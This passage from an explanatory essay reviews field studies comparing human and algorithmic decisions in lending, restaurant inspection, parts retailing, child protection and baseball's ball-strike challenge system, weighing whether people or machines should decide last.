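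The machine was simple. Jansen and colleagues describe it in their online appendix as an equation, fitted by regression, that estimated the risk of default from facts such as credit score and income. The human underwriters used guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers.

The machine's lead in profit was widest for risky borrowers, at 4.1 points among the quarter with the lowest credit scores, compared with 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. The published version, *Rise of the Machines* (2024), adds that people did much worse on complex loans, where default is hard to predict, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable.

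The gap also widened where underwriters had a reason to bend the rules. If a risky borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Underwriters bid against other lenders for each loan, and could improve their chance of winning by placing a risky borrower just under the limit and offering a lower rate. Among loans just under the limit, the machine's default rate after three years was 8 points lower than the underwriters', and its lead in profit grew to 7.5 points. Indarte's (2021) discussion of the study, also titled *Rise of the Machines*, reports that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. It also suggests that complex loans may simply be easier to manipulate. If so, the results on complex loans are weaker evidence about human ability than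 they seem, and the lender could have closed part of the gap by changing how it paid underwriters.

The 10.2% figure measures profit per dollar lent. A lender that charges more may make fewer loans, so its total profit may not rise as much.

The experiment compares people alone with a machine alone, so it doesn't show who should make the final decision. Underwriters might have done better if they had seen the machine's assessment before making the final decision, and combining their judgment with the machine's might have beaten the machine alone. The 10.2% could therefore be larger or smaller than the efficiency lost by requiring a human to decide last.

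### Good at finding facts, poor at weighing them

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) suggests why combining human and machine judgment might help. It covers more than 30,000 small-business loans made in China between 2011 and 2015 by loan officers who had no algorithm to advise them. All borrowers paid roughly the same interest rate, so an officer's main decision was how much to lend.

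Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment. He then calculated that profit on the rest would have been at least 38% higher if the lender had given the larger loans to the borrowers the model rated safer. This estimate comes from past loans, not a trial.

The officers' decisions depended on between 25 and 56 pieces of information in the file, although 147 helped to predict repayment. Officers also cut loans by more than was justified when the accounting figures were strikingly bad. Such figures did indicate a higher risk of default, since they appeared in the files of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't.

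Officers could also phone borrowers and ask questions. To isolate what they learned this way, Liu predicted each officer's decisions from the file and treated the unexplained part as soft information. This part strongly predicted how the loans turned out. Officers gathered more soft information when the file contained a striking figure, perhaps because a phone call could reveal whether a sudden change in cash flow meant anything.

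These officers were worse than a model at weighing the facts in the file, but they were good at finding new ones. A lender might therefore do best by having officers talk to borrowers and letting a model do the final weighing, though Liu did not test such an AI-last arrangement.

### A lender that brought its officers back

A lender in Zhejiang, China, has tried three of the arrangements. Its loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020. It switched to full automation in 2021 and to a human-last process in mid-2023. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved under the human-last process in 2024.

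The lender had two reasons for bringing people back. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset a high risk by charging more. Competition had also pushed it to lend to a broader range of small businesses, where it expected soft information to matter more. The cap did not require human decisions, so giving people the final say was the lender's own choice. That choice reflects its managers' expectations and is not evidence that they were right.

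The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It recommends terms even when it recommends refusal. The lender then assigns the application at random to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
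|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

Profit under the officer's terms comes from actual repayments. Nobody can observe what the AI's terms would have earned, so Chen and colleagues estimated it with three main assumptions:

1. The borrower would have drawn on the AI's credit line in the same proportion as on the officer's.
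2. The borrower would have repaid, or failed to repay, on the same pattern.
3. If the AI advised refusal, the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate.

In one of their examples, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%. The officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. The loan earned 5,933 yuan, with later payments discounted. Since the AI's line was half as large, the researchers assumed the borrower would have drawn 50,000 yuan under it, which would have earned 3,491 yuan. They attributed the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent, to the officer.

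By this method, officers added an average of 1,044 yuan per loan, or 8.6%. The figure excludes their pay, including pay for time spent on applicants they refused. Their contribution averaged only 0.2% of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of about 6%. Officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

### When officers added profit and when they reduced it

Officers had to write down the reasons for each decision, which gave Chen and colleagues an unusually direct view of soft information. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The researchers compared loans with such notes and loans without them. They did the same for signs that an officer's aims might differ from the lender's, and for signs of fatigue or distrust of the AI.

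The table shows how the officer's contribution differed from that on other loans, in yuan per 10,000 yuan lent.

| Feature of the loan or decision | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment from the officer | +37 | +26 | +48 |
| Notes on business prospects | +22 | +2 | +47 |
| Notes on family support | +46 | +20 | +79 |
| Notes explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +44 | +40 | +48 |
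| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +22 | +27 | +15 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −100 | −157 | −31 |
| Sales employee in a remote area | −60 | −88 | −20 |
| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | −70 | −60 | −94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −147 | −132 | −172 |
| Officer asked for data the AI had already used | −48 | −35 | −74 |
| Decision at a peak hour | −23 | 0 | −60 |
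| Decision close to a public holiday | −39 | −22 | −85 |

Soft information had real but small effects, between 3.5% and 7.5% of the standard deviation. Shared origins, weak supervision of remote sales staff and pressure to approve more loans had larger effects, between 9.7% and 16.2%. All the features together, along with the month, the industry and the officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, so a lender couldn't use them to predict which individual decisions to leave to people.

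The largest effect, for borrowers with other loans, is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. They reason that officers should know to defer in these complicated cases, because the AI is especially good at them and the lender's software flags them. But officers may be worse at complicated loans, as the US car underwriters were.

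Questioning an AI can also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, a professor at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. A lender that gives people the final decision would want to encourage them to examine recommendations, but not to discount them out of pride.

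The columns for the two halves of the year show results before and after the lender changed its officers' incentives. Until July 2024 it did not explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated officers. From 1 July it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, officers made better use of what they had learned about family support and business prospects, and the cost of shared origins fell by about four fifths. But distrust of the AI, decisions at peak hours and decisions by officers who had fallen behind their colleagues all cost more than before.

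In terms of the copying argument, the new policy seems to have brought officers' aims closer to the lender's without correcting the weight they gave the AI. Officers who are held responsible for defaults may trust their own judgement more, even where the AI's is better. But the evidence is only a comparison of two periods, and the lender also separated its approval staff from its sales staff at about the same time, which could explain some of the change.

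### Would the AI's terms have earned less?

Whether officers added anything on average depends heavily on the first assumption in the profit estimate. In the researchers' example, the officer's loan earned 5.9% of the amount lent, while the AI's would have earned 7.0%, so the officer made more money only by lending twice as much.

If the borrower had needed 100,000 yuan and drawn all of it under either credit line, the lender would have made about 6,980 yuan on the AI's terms, because the AI's limit allowed that amount and the higher rate would have applied to all of it. The officer would then have reduced the lender's profit by about 1,050 yuan instead of adding 2,442. Officers' larger credit lines account for much of their measured contribution, so their average contribution over all loans could also turn negative.

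Chen and colleagues consider this alternative unrealistic, because borrowing rose by about 0.9 yuan for each extra yuan of credit. But officers may give larger credit lines to borrowers who want more money, in which case the larger lines didn't cause the extra borrowing. When the researchers repeated their analysis with the alternative assumption, only two of the five kinds of soft information still had a statistically clear effect, while all three signs of conflicting aims did. The evidence that officers' own incentives reduce profit is therefore stronger than the evidence that soft information raises it.

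Liu (2026), who also studied the earlier Chinese lender, discusses the paper in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* and most strongly criticizes the second assumption, that a borrower would repay in the same way under either set of terms. If an officer lends 200,000 yuan to a borrower who could have repaid the AI's smaller loan of 100,000, the officer's generosity causes the default, yet the method assumes that the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too. It therefore understates the damage in the cases where officers did the most harm.

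How much this matters depends on how often larger loans fail. Few of this lender's borrowers ultimately failed to repay the principal. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the lender may put pressure on late payers through their relatives and business contacts. About 16% of the loans still counted as in default because a payment was more than ten days late. Most of the effects remained when Chen and colleagues excluded these loans, but excluding them removes the cases in which lending too much did harm. Liu suggests estimating how the risk of late payment changes with a loan's size, interest rate and length, then applying that estimate to the AI's terms.

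The third assumption could understate how useful officers were. If the AI had refused an applicant and the lender had no other borrower, the money would have earned nothing. Officers would then deserve credit for all the profit on the loans they made that the AI would have refused, which were most of the sample. A lender looking for growth might well be in this position.

But the lender might have earned much of that profit without officers. If the AI turned down many good borrowers and offered the rest too little, the lender could have lowered the approval cut-off and raised credit lines. Chen and colleagues compare officers with the AI under the lender's existing settings, so part of the officers' measured value may come from correcting settings that one manager could have changed for every applicant at once.

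The data also include only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the lender from keeping information on refused applicants. This is an example of the selective labels problem. The lender told the researchers that officers rarely refuse someone the AI would approve, so the effect on the average may be small. Liu argues that the missing refusals are a bigger problem for the estimates for soft information. The data include cases where an officer hears about a supportive family and approves the loan, but not cases where an officer hears the same story and refuses. This probably makes soft information look more valuable than it is. Liu would want to know what share of AI-approved applicants the officers refused, and would worry little if it were under 5% but much more at 20–30%.

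Soft information is the best reason in these studies for involving a person, but a weaker reason for giving that person the final decision. Chen and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to sort the officers' comments by topic after research assistants had labelled 2,000 of them. Software could therefore read at least some of what officers had learned. The lender could have kept the interviews and had an AI make the final decision from the notes, which would have limited the effect of shared origins and approval targets.

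Chen and colleagues describe a study by Cao and co-authors that similarly used stock analysts' forecasts as an input to an AI's forecast. The analysts' forecasts were most valuable for companies that are hard to assess, such as those with volatile earnings. Loan officers might still slant their notes or be unable to put an impression into words.

### Giving lenders more room to depart from the machine

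A randomised experiment compares what two groups actually did, so it doesn't rely on hypothetical profits. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports one with 428 firms that offer trade credit, which means they let business customers pay later. The firms used Credit2B, a service that scores these customers and recommends a credit limit for each. The average firm had more than 7,000 customers, so it could not study them all closely.

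In November 2018, Credit2B gave about half the firms a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. It told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other firms saw only the recommendation. Over the next three months, departures from the recommendation grew by 18% more among firms with the slider than among those without it.

The firms with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. But their credit risk improved only for very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that human relationships add less when models can use unconventional data.

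Where several lenders competed for the same customer, the firms with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more orders. A model trained only to predict late payment would classify these decisions as errors, but they may have been good business for a firm that wanted the sales. An override that looks harmful may therefore be a sign that the AI's goal is too narrow. The firm could fix this either by leaving the final decision to a person or by giving the AI a better goal.

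People made the final decision in both groups, and the experiment varied how easily they could depart from the machine's recommendation. According to Sutherland's commentary, *Technology is changing lending*, firms without the slider could also depart from it. The results therefore show the value of some extra discretion, but not the value of having people make the final decision. The study was also short, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

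### Did people protect lenders in the pandemic?

A lender might accept a small loss every year from keeping people in charge if they protected it when conditions changed suddenly and its model failed. The COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to test whether they do. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) uses data on about 4.5 million US new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022, including whether a person or an automated system approved each loan.

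Khoei made two comparisons. The first used the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, which automated more of their decisions above certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, but those just above it were about 8 percentage points more likely to get an automated decision. The second compared lenders that automated every decision with lenders that used both people and machines.

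Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions near the cut-offs led to similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans did worse relative to the alternative in both comparisons.

| Default within | Rise for automated loans near the cut-offs | Rise at fully automated lenders |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.6 points |

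The results support the idea that people protect against model failure, but the figures near the cut-offs are too large to take at face value. Only 2.7% of all borrowers near the cut-offs defaulted within three years. The 14.3-point figure applies only to the roughly one borrower in twelve for whom the cut-off changed who decided, and the margin of error puts it anywhere between about 2.5 and 26 points.

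The apparent decline in automated decisions could also reflect a general fall in defaults. Among borrowers who took loans before the pandemic, 4.8% of those just below the cut-offs defaulted within three years, compared with 3.5% of those just above. The average over the whole period was lower than either figure, so later loans must have defaulted less often. When defaults fall generally, the gap between weaker and stronger borrowers tends to shrink. Khoei's calculation assumes that credit scores relate to default in the same way throughout, so this shrinking gap could appear as a decline in automated decisions, which were more common above the cut-offs.

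This problem affects the comparison between lenders less, because that comparison adjusts for how borrowers with different credit scores and incomes fared in each period. But before the pandemic, 2.2% of loans from fully automated lenders defaulted within three years, compared with 8.3% at the mixed lenders, so the mixed lenders had far more room to improve as defaults fell.

The terms of the loans give more direct evidence that people adapted. After the pandemic began, automated loans near the cut-offs became larger, relative to the value of the car, than loans approved by people. Khoei interprets this as underwriters becoming more cautious while the models stayed the same. Government relief had made many borrowers' credit scores look better than their finances warranted, and an underwriter could allow for that, or for likely layoffs in a borrower's industry. But the data don't record the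 underwriters' reasoning. Automated loans also carried higher interest rates, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

The gap near the cut-offs later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with new data. Any protection that human judgement gave was therefore temporary, and lenders could do little to expand it when they needed it. The automated share of loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which Khoei attributes to a shortage of trained underwriters; fully automated lenders had none.

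The mixed lenders used selective automation, in which a machine made the clear decisions and referred the rest to a credit analyst, who judged them without seeing everything behind the machine's assessment. The study does not show that a person who reviews an AI's recommendation on every loan would notice that the AI had gone wrong. The recommendation might even mislead a reviewer who had learned to trust it in calmer years.

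Whether this protection justifies having people decide every loan depends on how often shocks occur. Suppose a machine's default rate is 1 point lower than people's in normal times and 3 points higher in a crisis. Having people decide every loan would reduce defaults only if the lender made more than a quarter of its loans during crises. A cheaper precaution would be to have people decide a small share of loans in normal times, so that the lender had a practised team it could expand when conditions changed.

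## Inspectors, merchants and caseworkers who can override a score

Nobody could observe what the Chinese lender would have earned on its AI's terms, because officers made the final decision on every loan. Some organisations outside lending have come closer to a direct comparison. Boston put restaurants chosen by inspectors and restaurants chosen by algorithms on the same lists, and a car-parts retailer ignored its buyers' overrides in some stores. A county in Colorado gave child-protection workers a risk score for some families and withheld it for others.

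### Two algorithms for Boston's restaurant inspectors

Boston's inspectors are supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reach only about 40% of them, so it matters which ones they choose. The city scores violations by severity, with one point for a minor violation such as a building defect, two for a critical one, and five for a risk of food-borne illness such as poor refrigeration.

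*Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016) describes a public contest to predict these scores, which the researchers ran with the city and the review site Yelp. Entrants could use Yelp's reviews and the records of almost 35,000 past inspections. The researchers tested the final algorithms against the city's 364 inspections over the next six weeks, which found violations worth 3,604 points. They projected that the same number of visits would have found 5,406 points (50% more) if the winning algorithm had chosen the restaurants, and 4,756 (32% more) if the runner-up had. They based their estimate that Boston could be 30–50% more productive on these projections, but nobody knew what inspectors would have found at restaurants they hadn't visited.

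The city tried the idea in February and March 2016. According to *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), it used the runner-up's algorithm, which it expected to be easier to run in-house. This algorithm combined past violations with Yelp data such as ratings, prices and opening hours. A second, much simpler algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections.

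Each inspector also ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The city then merged the top choices from all three rankings into one list per inspector, shuffled it, and asked the inspector to visit the restaurants in that order. The city told inspectors that its data team had added some of the restaurants, but didn't mention an algorithm.

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the pilot. The table covers the restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20, and uses figures from an earlier working paper of the same name by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues.

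| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Points found per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Yelp algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors were about twice as likely to visit restaurants that only they had ranked highly as those that only an algorithm had. But when they visited the algorithms' choices, they found about five more violation points than at their own, equivalent to one extra violation of the most serious kind. The algorithms therefore predicted at least as well as the contest had suggested. The simple algorithm did about as well as the one that used Yelp data, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about four points in either direction.

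### What the inspectors' choices cost

The table allows a rough estimate of what the city lost by letting inspectors choose. The 280 inspections behind it averaged 9.2 points. If inspectors had followed the shuffled lists, the average would have been about 10.3. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm ranked highly, it would have been about 13, or 41% more than the actual average.

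These estimates assume that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited in the same row. An inspector who knew that a restaurant had a careful new owner might have had good reason to skip it. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had picked restaurants from the top of the algorithms' rankings, and found that they hadn't. But violations barely varied with rank within the top 20, so this check could easily have missed inspectors who picked out the dirtier restaurants in some other way.

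Still, inspectors would have needed remarkable judgement to match the algorithms. The restaurants on the algorithms' lists that inspectors visited averaged 13 points. The ones they skipped would have had to average less than 8 for the algorithms' choices to have been no better overall than the inspections that took place. Inspectors who could tell clean restaurants from dirty ones that well would probably have found more than 6.8 points at the places only they had chosen.

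The pilot probably improved decisions a little. In the 2019 analysis by Glaeser and colleagues, which used a slightly different sample, restaurants on the inspectors' own lists averaged 8.2 points. The mixed lists therefore seem to have raised the points found per visit by roughly an eighth. Kim and colleagues write in one summary that the algorithms' gains "did not result in improved decisions", and in another that they "do not fully translate" into better ones. The second fits these numbers better. The city kept exploring such targeting for a few years, then returned to its old system.

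Inspectors could ignore every list, so the pilot compares human and algorithmic choices within a human-last arrangement. The 41% is a rough estimate of what the city would have gained by fully automating the choice of restaurants, with people still carrying out the inspections. An AI-last arrangement would also have used the inspectors' rankings, but these might have added little. Restaurants that both algorithms ranked highly averaged 14.9 points, and those that the inspector also ranked highly averaged 15.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

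### A retailer that ignored some of its buyers' overrides

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, two business school professors, studied a replacement car parts retailer that tested overrides more directly. Its customers rarely wait for an order, because they need their cars. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how the retailer built a tool to forecast demand for each part in each store, using local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The tool recommended removing slow-selling parts. The retailer's buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations.

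Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report that buyers' overrides reduced a retailer's profit by 5.77%. For 12 months, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in a randomly chosen group of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

The buyers did better than the tool with parts that were new to the market, where their overrides raised profit by more than 23%, according to George Mason University. The tool had little sales history for a new part, but a buyer could ask the supplier how it was selling. Suppliers know this early because car dealers buy parts from them for warranty repairs, before most drivers turn to an independent retailer. But the great majority of the retailer's parts were older, and overrides on those lost money.

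In the stores that ignored overrides, the tool's recommendation was final for every part it flagged. The trial therefore compares letting a human make the final decision with fully automating these decisions. Because the retailer chose the stores at random and measured profit, the trial comes closer than the Boston pilot to measuring the efficiency loss.

The loss may be larger than 5.77%, because the retailer could have let buyers override the tool only on new parts. Suppose new parts earned 5% of profit in the fully automated stores, and buyers' overrides raised that part by 23%. Total profit would then be about 1.2% higher than under full automation. Letting buyers override everything would earn less than this selective arrangement by about 6.9% of the automated stores' profit.

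However, the retailer might have recovered much of that money while still letting buyers decide. When the trial measured their overrides, nobody had yet shown buyers which kinds lost money. If buyers learned that their instincts worked for new parts but not for old ones, they might override the tool less often and more profitably.

The trial also doesn't show what buyers would do if none of their overrides counted. Some stores still followed the buyers' decisions, so the buyers had a reason to keep talking to suppliers. If the tool decided everywhere, they might stop, as Athey and colleagues' model of authority and effort predicts.

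To keep using the buyers' knowledge, George Mason University suggests that buyers choose which products the retailer sells and the algorithm then decide which stores should stock them. This is close to an AI-last arrangement, but the trial didn't test it.

### Caseworkers who used a score without following it

The results were quite different in child protection. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Team members must agree on each decision, and they investigate about 30% of reports.

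The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The researchers assigned whole households at random, so siblings were in the same group. In one group, teams could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 for each child. It predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. The score relied mainly on the household's past contact with child-protection services and did not use the new allegation. Teams didn't have to consult it, but their notes show they did in at least 73% of cases.

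Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. The evidence was slightly stronger for a broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. The share of children in the worst 1% on this index was 60% lower, though the researchers hadn't registered that comparison in advance.

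Teams with the score chose different families to investigate at each level of risk, but they did not investigate more families or become more likely to investigate high-scoring ones. Measuring only how far their decisions moved with the score would therefore suggest extreme under-response. Among children with the highest score whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

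Workers had good reasons not to follow the score mechanically. State law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has a low score because it has no history. They shouldn't investigate a complaint that doesn't legally amount to abuse or neglect, even if the family's long history gives it a high score. Workers had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. The algorithm predicted only how much danger a child was in, so the team still had to judge how much an investigation would help.

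Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by summarising a family's history. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind it, but with a summary they could spend more of the discussion on what had changed. When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also about 4 points more likely to include words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The notes are only indirect evidence of what the workers were thinking, and the trial can't rule out that seeing any number would have prompted them to look harder at a family's past.

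### Would the score alone have protected children as well?

The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone. People made the final decision in both groups, so the trial shows the value of giving them the score but can't show the value of letting them make the final decision.

Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They started from the group without the tool and divided it by what the workers had decided and what the algorithm would have decided:

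1. If the two agreed, the researchers used what actually happened to the child.
2. If only the workers had chosen to investigate, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the algorithm.
3. If only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

Workers who had the score did better than this favourable version of the algorithm unless investigations were implausibly effective, but the difference was within the margin of error. The estimates of harm therefore don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that people with the score "would outperform" automation, although the assumptions favoured the algorithm.

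The algorithm was also a weak substitute for a team because it couldn't use the text of the new report, which often matters more to the decision than the family's history does. The trial is a good example of people improving on a narrow score when they make the final decision, but it doesn't measure how well an AI would do if it read the report and the team's notes before making that decision itself.

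### Do overrides serve aims the algorithm doesn't measure?

Inspectors in Boston may have had good reasons to pass over restaurants with more violations. Managers of other inspection departments would probably agree. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 departments, and all of them gave inspectors considerable authority over whom to visit. No algorithm required them to do so, and most of the departments in the earlier working paper didn't use one.

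That paper, by Glaeser and colleagues, reports on 29 of the departments in more detail. More than 70% rated the importance of inspectors' discretion as 4 or 5 out of 5. One manager said that inspectors know to visit restaurants near a baseball stadium before the season starts. Others wanted inspectors to group nearby restaurants to save driving, and two departments thought discretion helped prevent burnout. At one department with an algorithm, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used its recommendations.

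If Boston's inspectors were pursuing other aims, they should have achieved something in exchange for the five points they gave up at each visit. Glaeser and colleagues looked for four such benefits:

- **Less travel.** This was the inspectors' most common explanation. But there was often a restaurant from the algorithms' rankings closer to them than the one they went to next. The comparison looks at one trip at a time, so it could miss savings over a whole day's route.
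- **Overdue visits.** An average of 181 days had passed since the last inspection of the restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly, compared with 165 and 153 days for the two algorithms' choices. These differences could be chance.
- **More serious violations.** The algorithms' choices had slightly more violations at all three levels of severity.
- **More popular restaurants.** The inspectors' choices did not have clearly more Yelp reviews or higher ratings.

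Inspectors did favour older restaurants and, to a small extent, chains and seafood restaurants. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated these features with violations. That suggests inspectors had the same aim as the algorithms but used less accurate rules of thumb. Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to consider other aims, but that the overrides did not improve the results overall.

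Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The Boston data don't show whether overrides made inspections fairer. Glaeser and colleagues found that the algorithms chose more restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, which some inspection departments told them was sensitive. They caution that inspectors who found fewer violations weren't necessarily making poor decisions. But the pilot doesn't show that inspectors departed from the lists because of this concern. A city that objected to such targeting could also limit it within the algorithm without giving inspectors more discretion.

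The pilot also did not measure deterrence. If an algorithm stopped sending inspectors to restaurants with good records, some owners might become careless. An inspector who still visited them occasionally would find few violations but might prevent some. Detecting this effect would require a longer trial that followed restaurants after the change.

Better evidence on fairness comes from Colorado, and it suggests that both the workers and the algorithm made decisions fairer. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, without clearly reducing harm to them any further. But workers without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when workers had the score. The sample included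 only 170 Black children, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The three studies also differ in how well they could have detected that people overrode a score to serve an aim it left out. Boston's evaluation mainly counted violations, which the algorithms predicted, so an override made for almost any other reason looked like a mistake unless the researchers checked for that reason. The retailer's profit covers more of what a firm wants, though one year's profit might not reflect the loyalty of a customer who found a rare part in stock. The Colorado researchers used hospital records, which the algorithm neither used nor predicted. If they had checked only whether workers investigated more high-scoring children, they would have concluded that the tool had changed nothing.

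## Baseball's challenge system, where the machine decides last

The inspectors, buyers and caseworkers could all overrule an algorithm. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting a machine overrule umpires on one kind of decision. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above the plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. A player who thinks the umpire was wrong can now appeal to a camera system, the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), whose ruling is final.

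Baseball's challenge system is a rare example of a large AI-last arrangement. It also avoids the selective labels problem because cameras record where every pitch went, which lets researchers count the umpires' mistakes whether or not anyone appealed.

### When players may challenge

The *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, sets out the rules. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, without help from coaches or teammates. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if it fails, so a team can correct any number of calls but be wrong only twice before extra innings. A team that has run out gets one more challenge for each extra inning.

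A player must therefore judge whether a call is worth the risk. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, express the choice as a formula. Let q be the probability that the call was wrong, G the number of runs a correction would be worth on average, and L the value of the challenge the team would lose by being wrong. A player should challenge when:

qG > (1 − q)L

In one game, a called third strike ended the first inning with two runners on base. Correcting the call would have been worth 0.782 runs, so a challenge made sense if its chance of success was above about 10%. The batter let the call stand, although tracking data showed the pitch missed the strike zone. In another game, a batter with nobody on base successfully challenged a first strike. That correction was worth only 0.032 runs, so he should have challenged only if he was at least 73% sure.

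### How many wrong calls did the machine correct?

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season and won 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The success rate had hardly changed since mid-June, when it was 53.3% after 4,452 challenges, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

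Pipping-Gamón and colleagues counted about 355,000 called pitches that players could have challenged over the season. Players therefore challenged about 3.0% of these calls, and the machine corrected 1.6% of the total. In April, players challenged 2.6% of calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, and the machine corrected about 1.4% of the total.

The share of wrong calls the challenge system corrected depends on how often umpires are wrong. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) cites a website that rated individual umpires between 91% and 96% accurate in 2025. The table applies the full-season correction rate to both ends of that range and a point in between.

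| Umpires' accuracy | Wrong calls per 1,000 | Corrected | Left standing | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 90 | 16 | 74 | 18% |
| 94% | 60 | 16 | 44 | 27% |
| 96% | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |

The league's average must lie between the first and last rows. Umpires probably made fewer mistakes in 2026 than in 2025, which would raise the share of wrong calls that were corrected. But even in the most favourable row, most of them stood.

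### The machine's ruling and the players' choice

The system corrects only a small share of wrong calls because players decide which calls the machine reviews. By the league's definition of the strike zone, the machine corrects every wrong call it reviews and never overturns a correct one.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimated the loss from this choice using 983 games from the second half of the season. They valued each correction by the runs it was expected to add for the batting team or save for the fielding team.

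| Arrangement | Value of corrections, in runs per game |
|---|---|
| Umpire's call always stands | 0 |
| Players challenge as they actually did | 0.452 |
| Players follow the best policy the researchers found | 0.536 |
| Machine corrects every wrong call worth correcting | 1.347 |

Players recovered about a third of the available value, and the rest was lost because people chose which calls to challenge. The estimate holds the umpires' calls and the rest of each game fixed.

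Better strategy would recover less than a tenth of the missing value. Under the recommended policy, players would challenge 6.1 times per game instead of 4.6 and accept a lower success rate of 44%. This would still leave 60% of the available value unrecovered, because players can't see exactly where a pitch went and are allowed only a few failed challenges.

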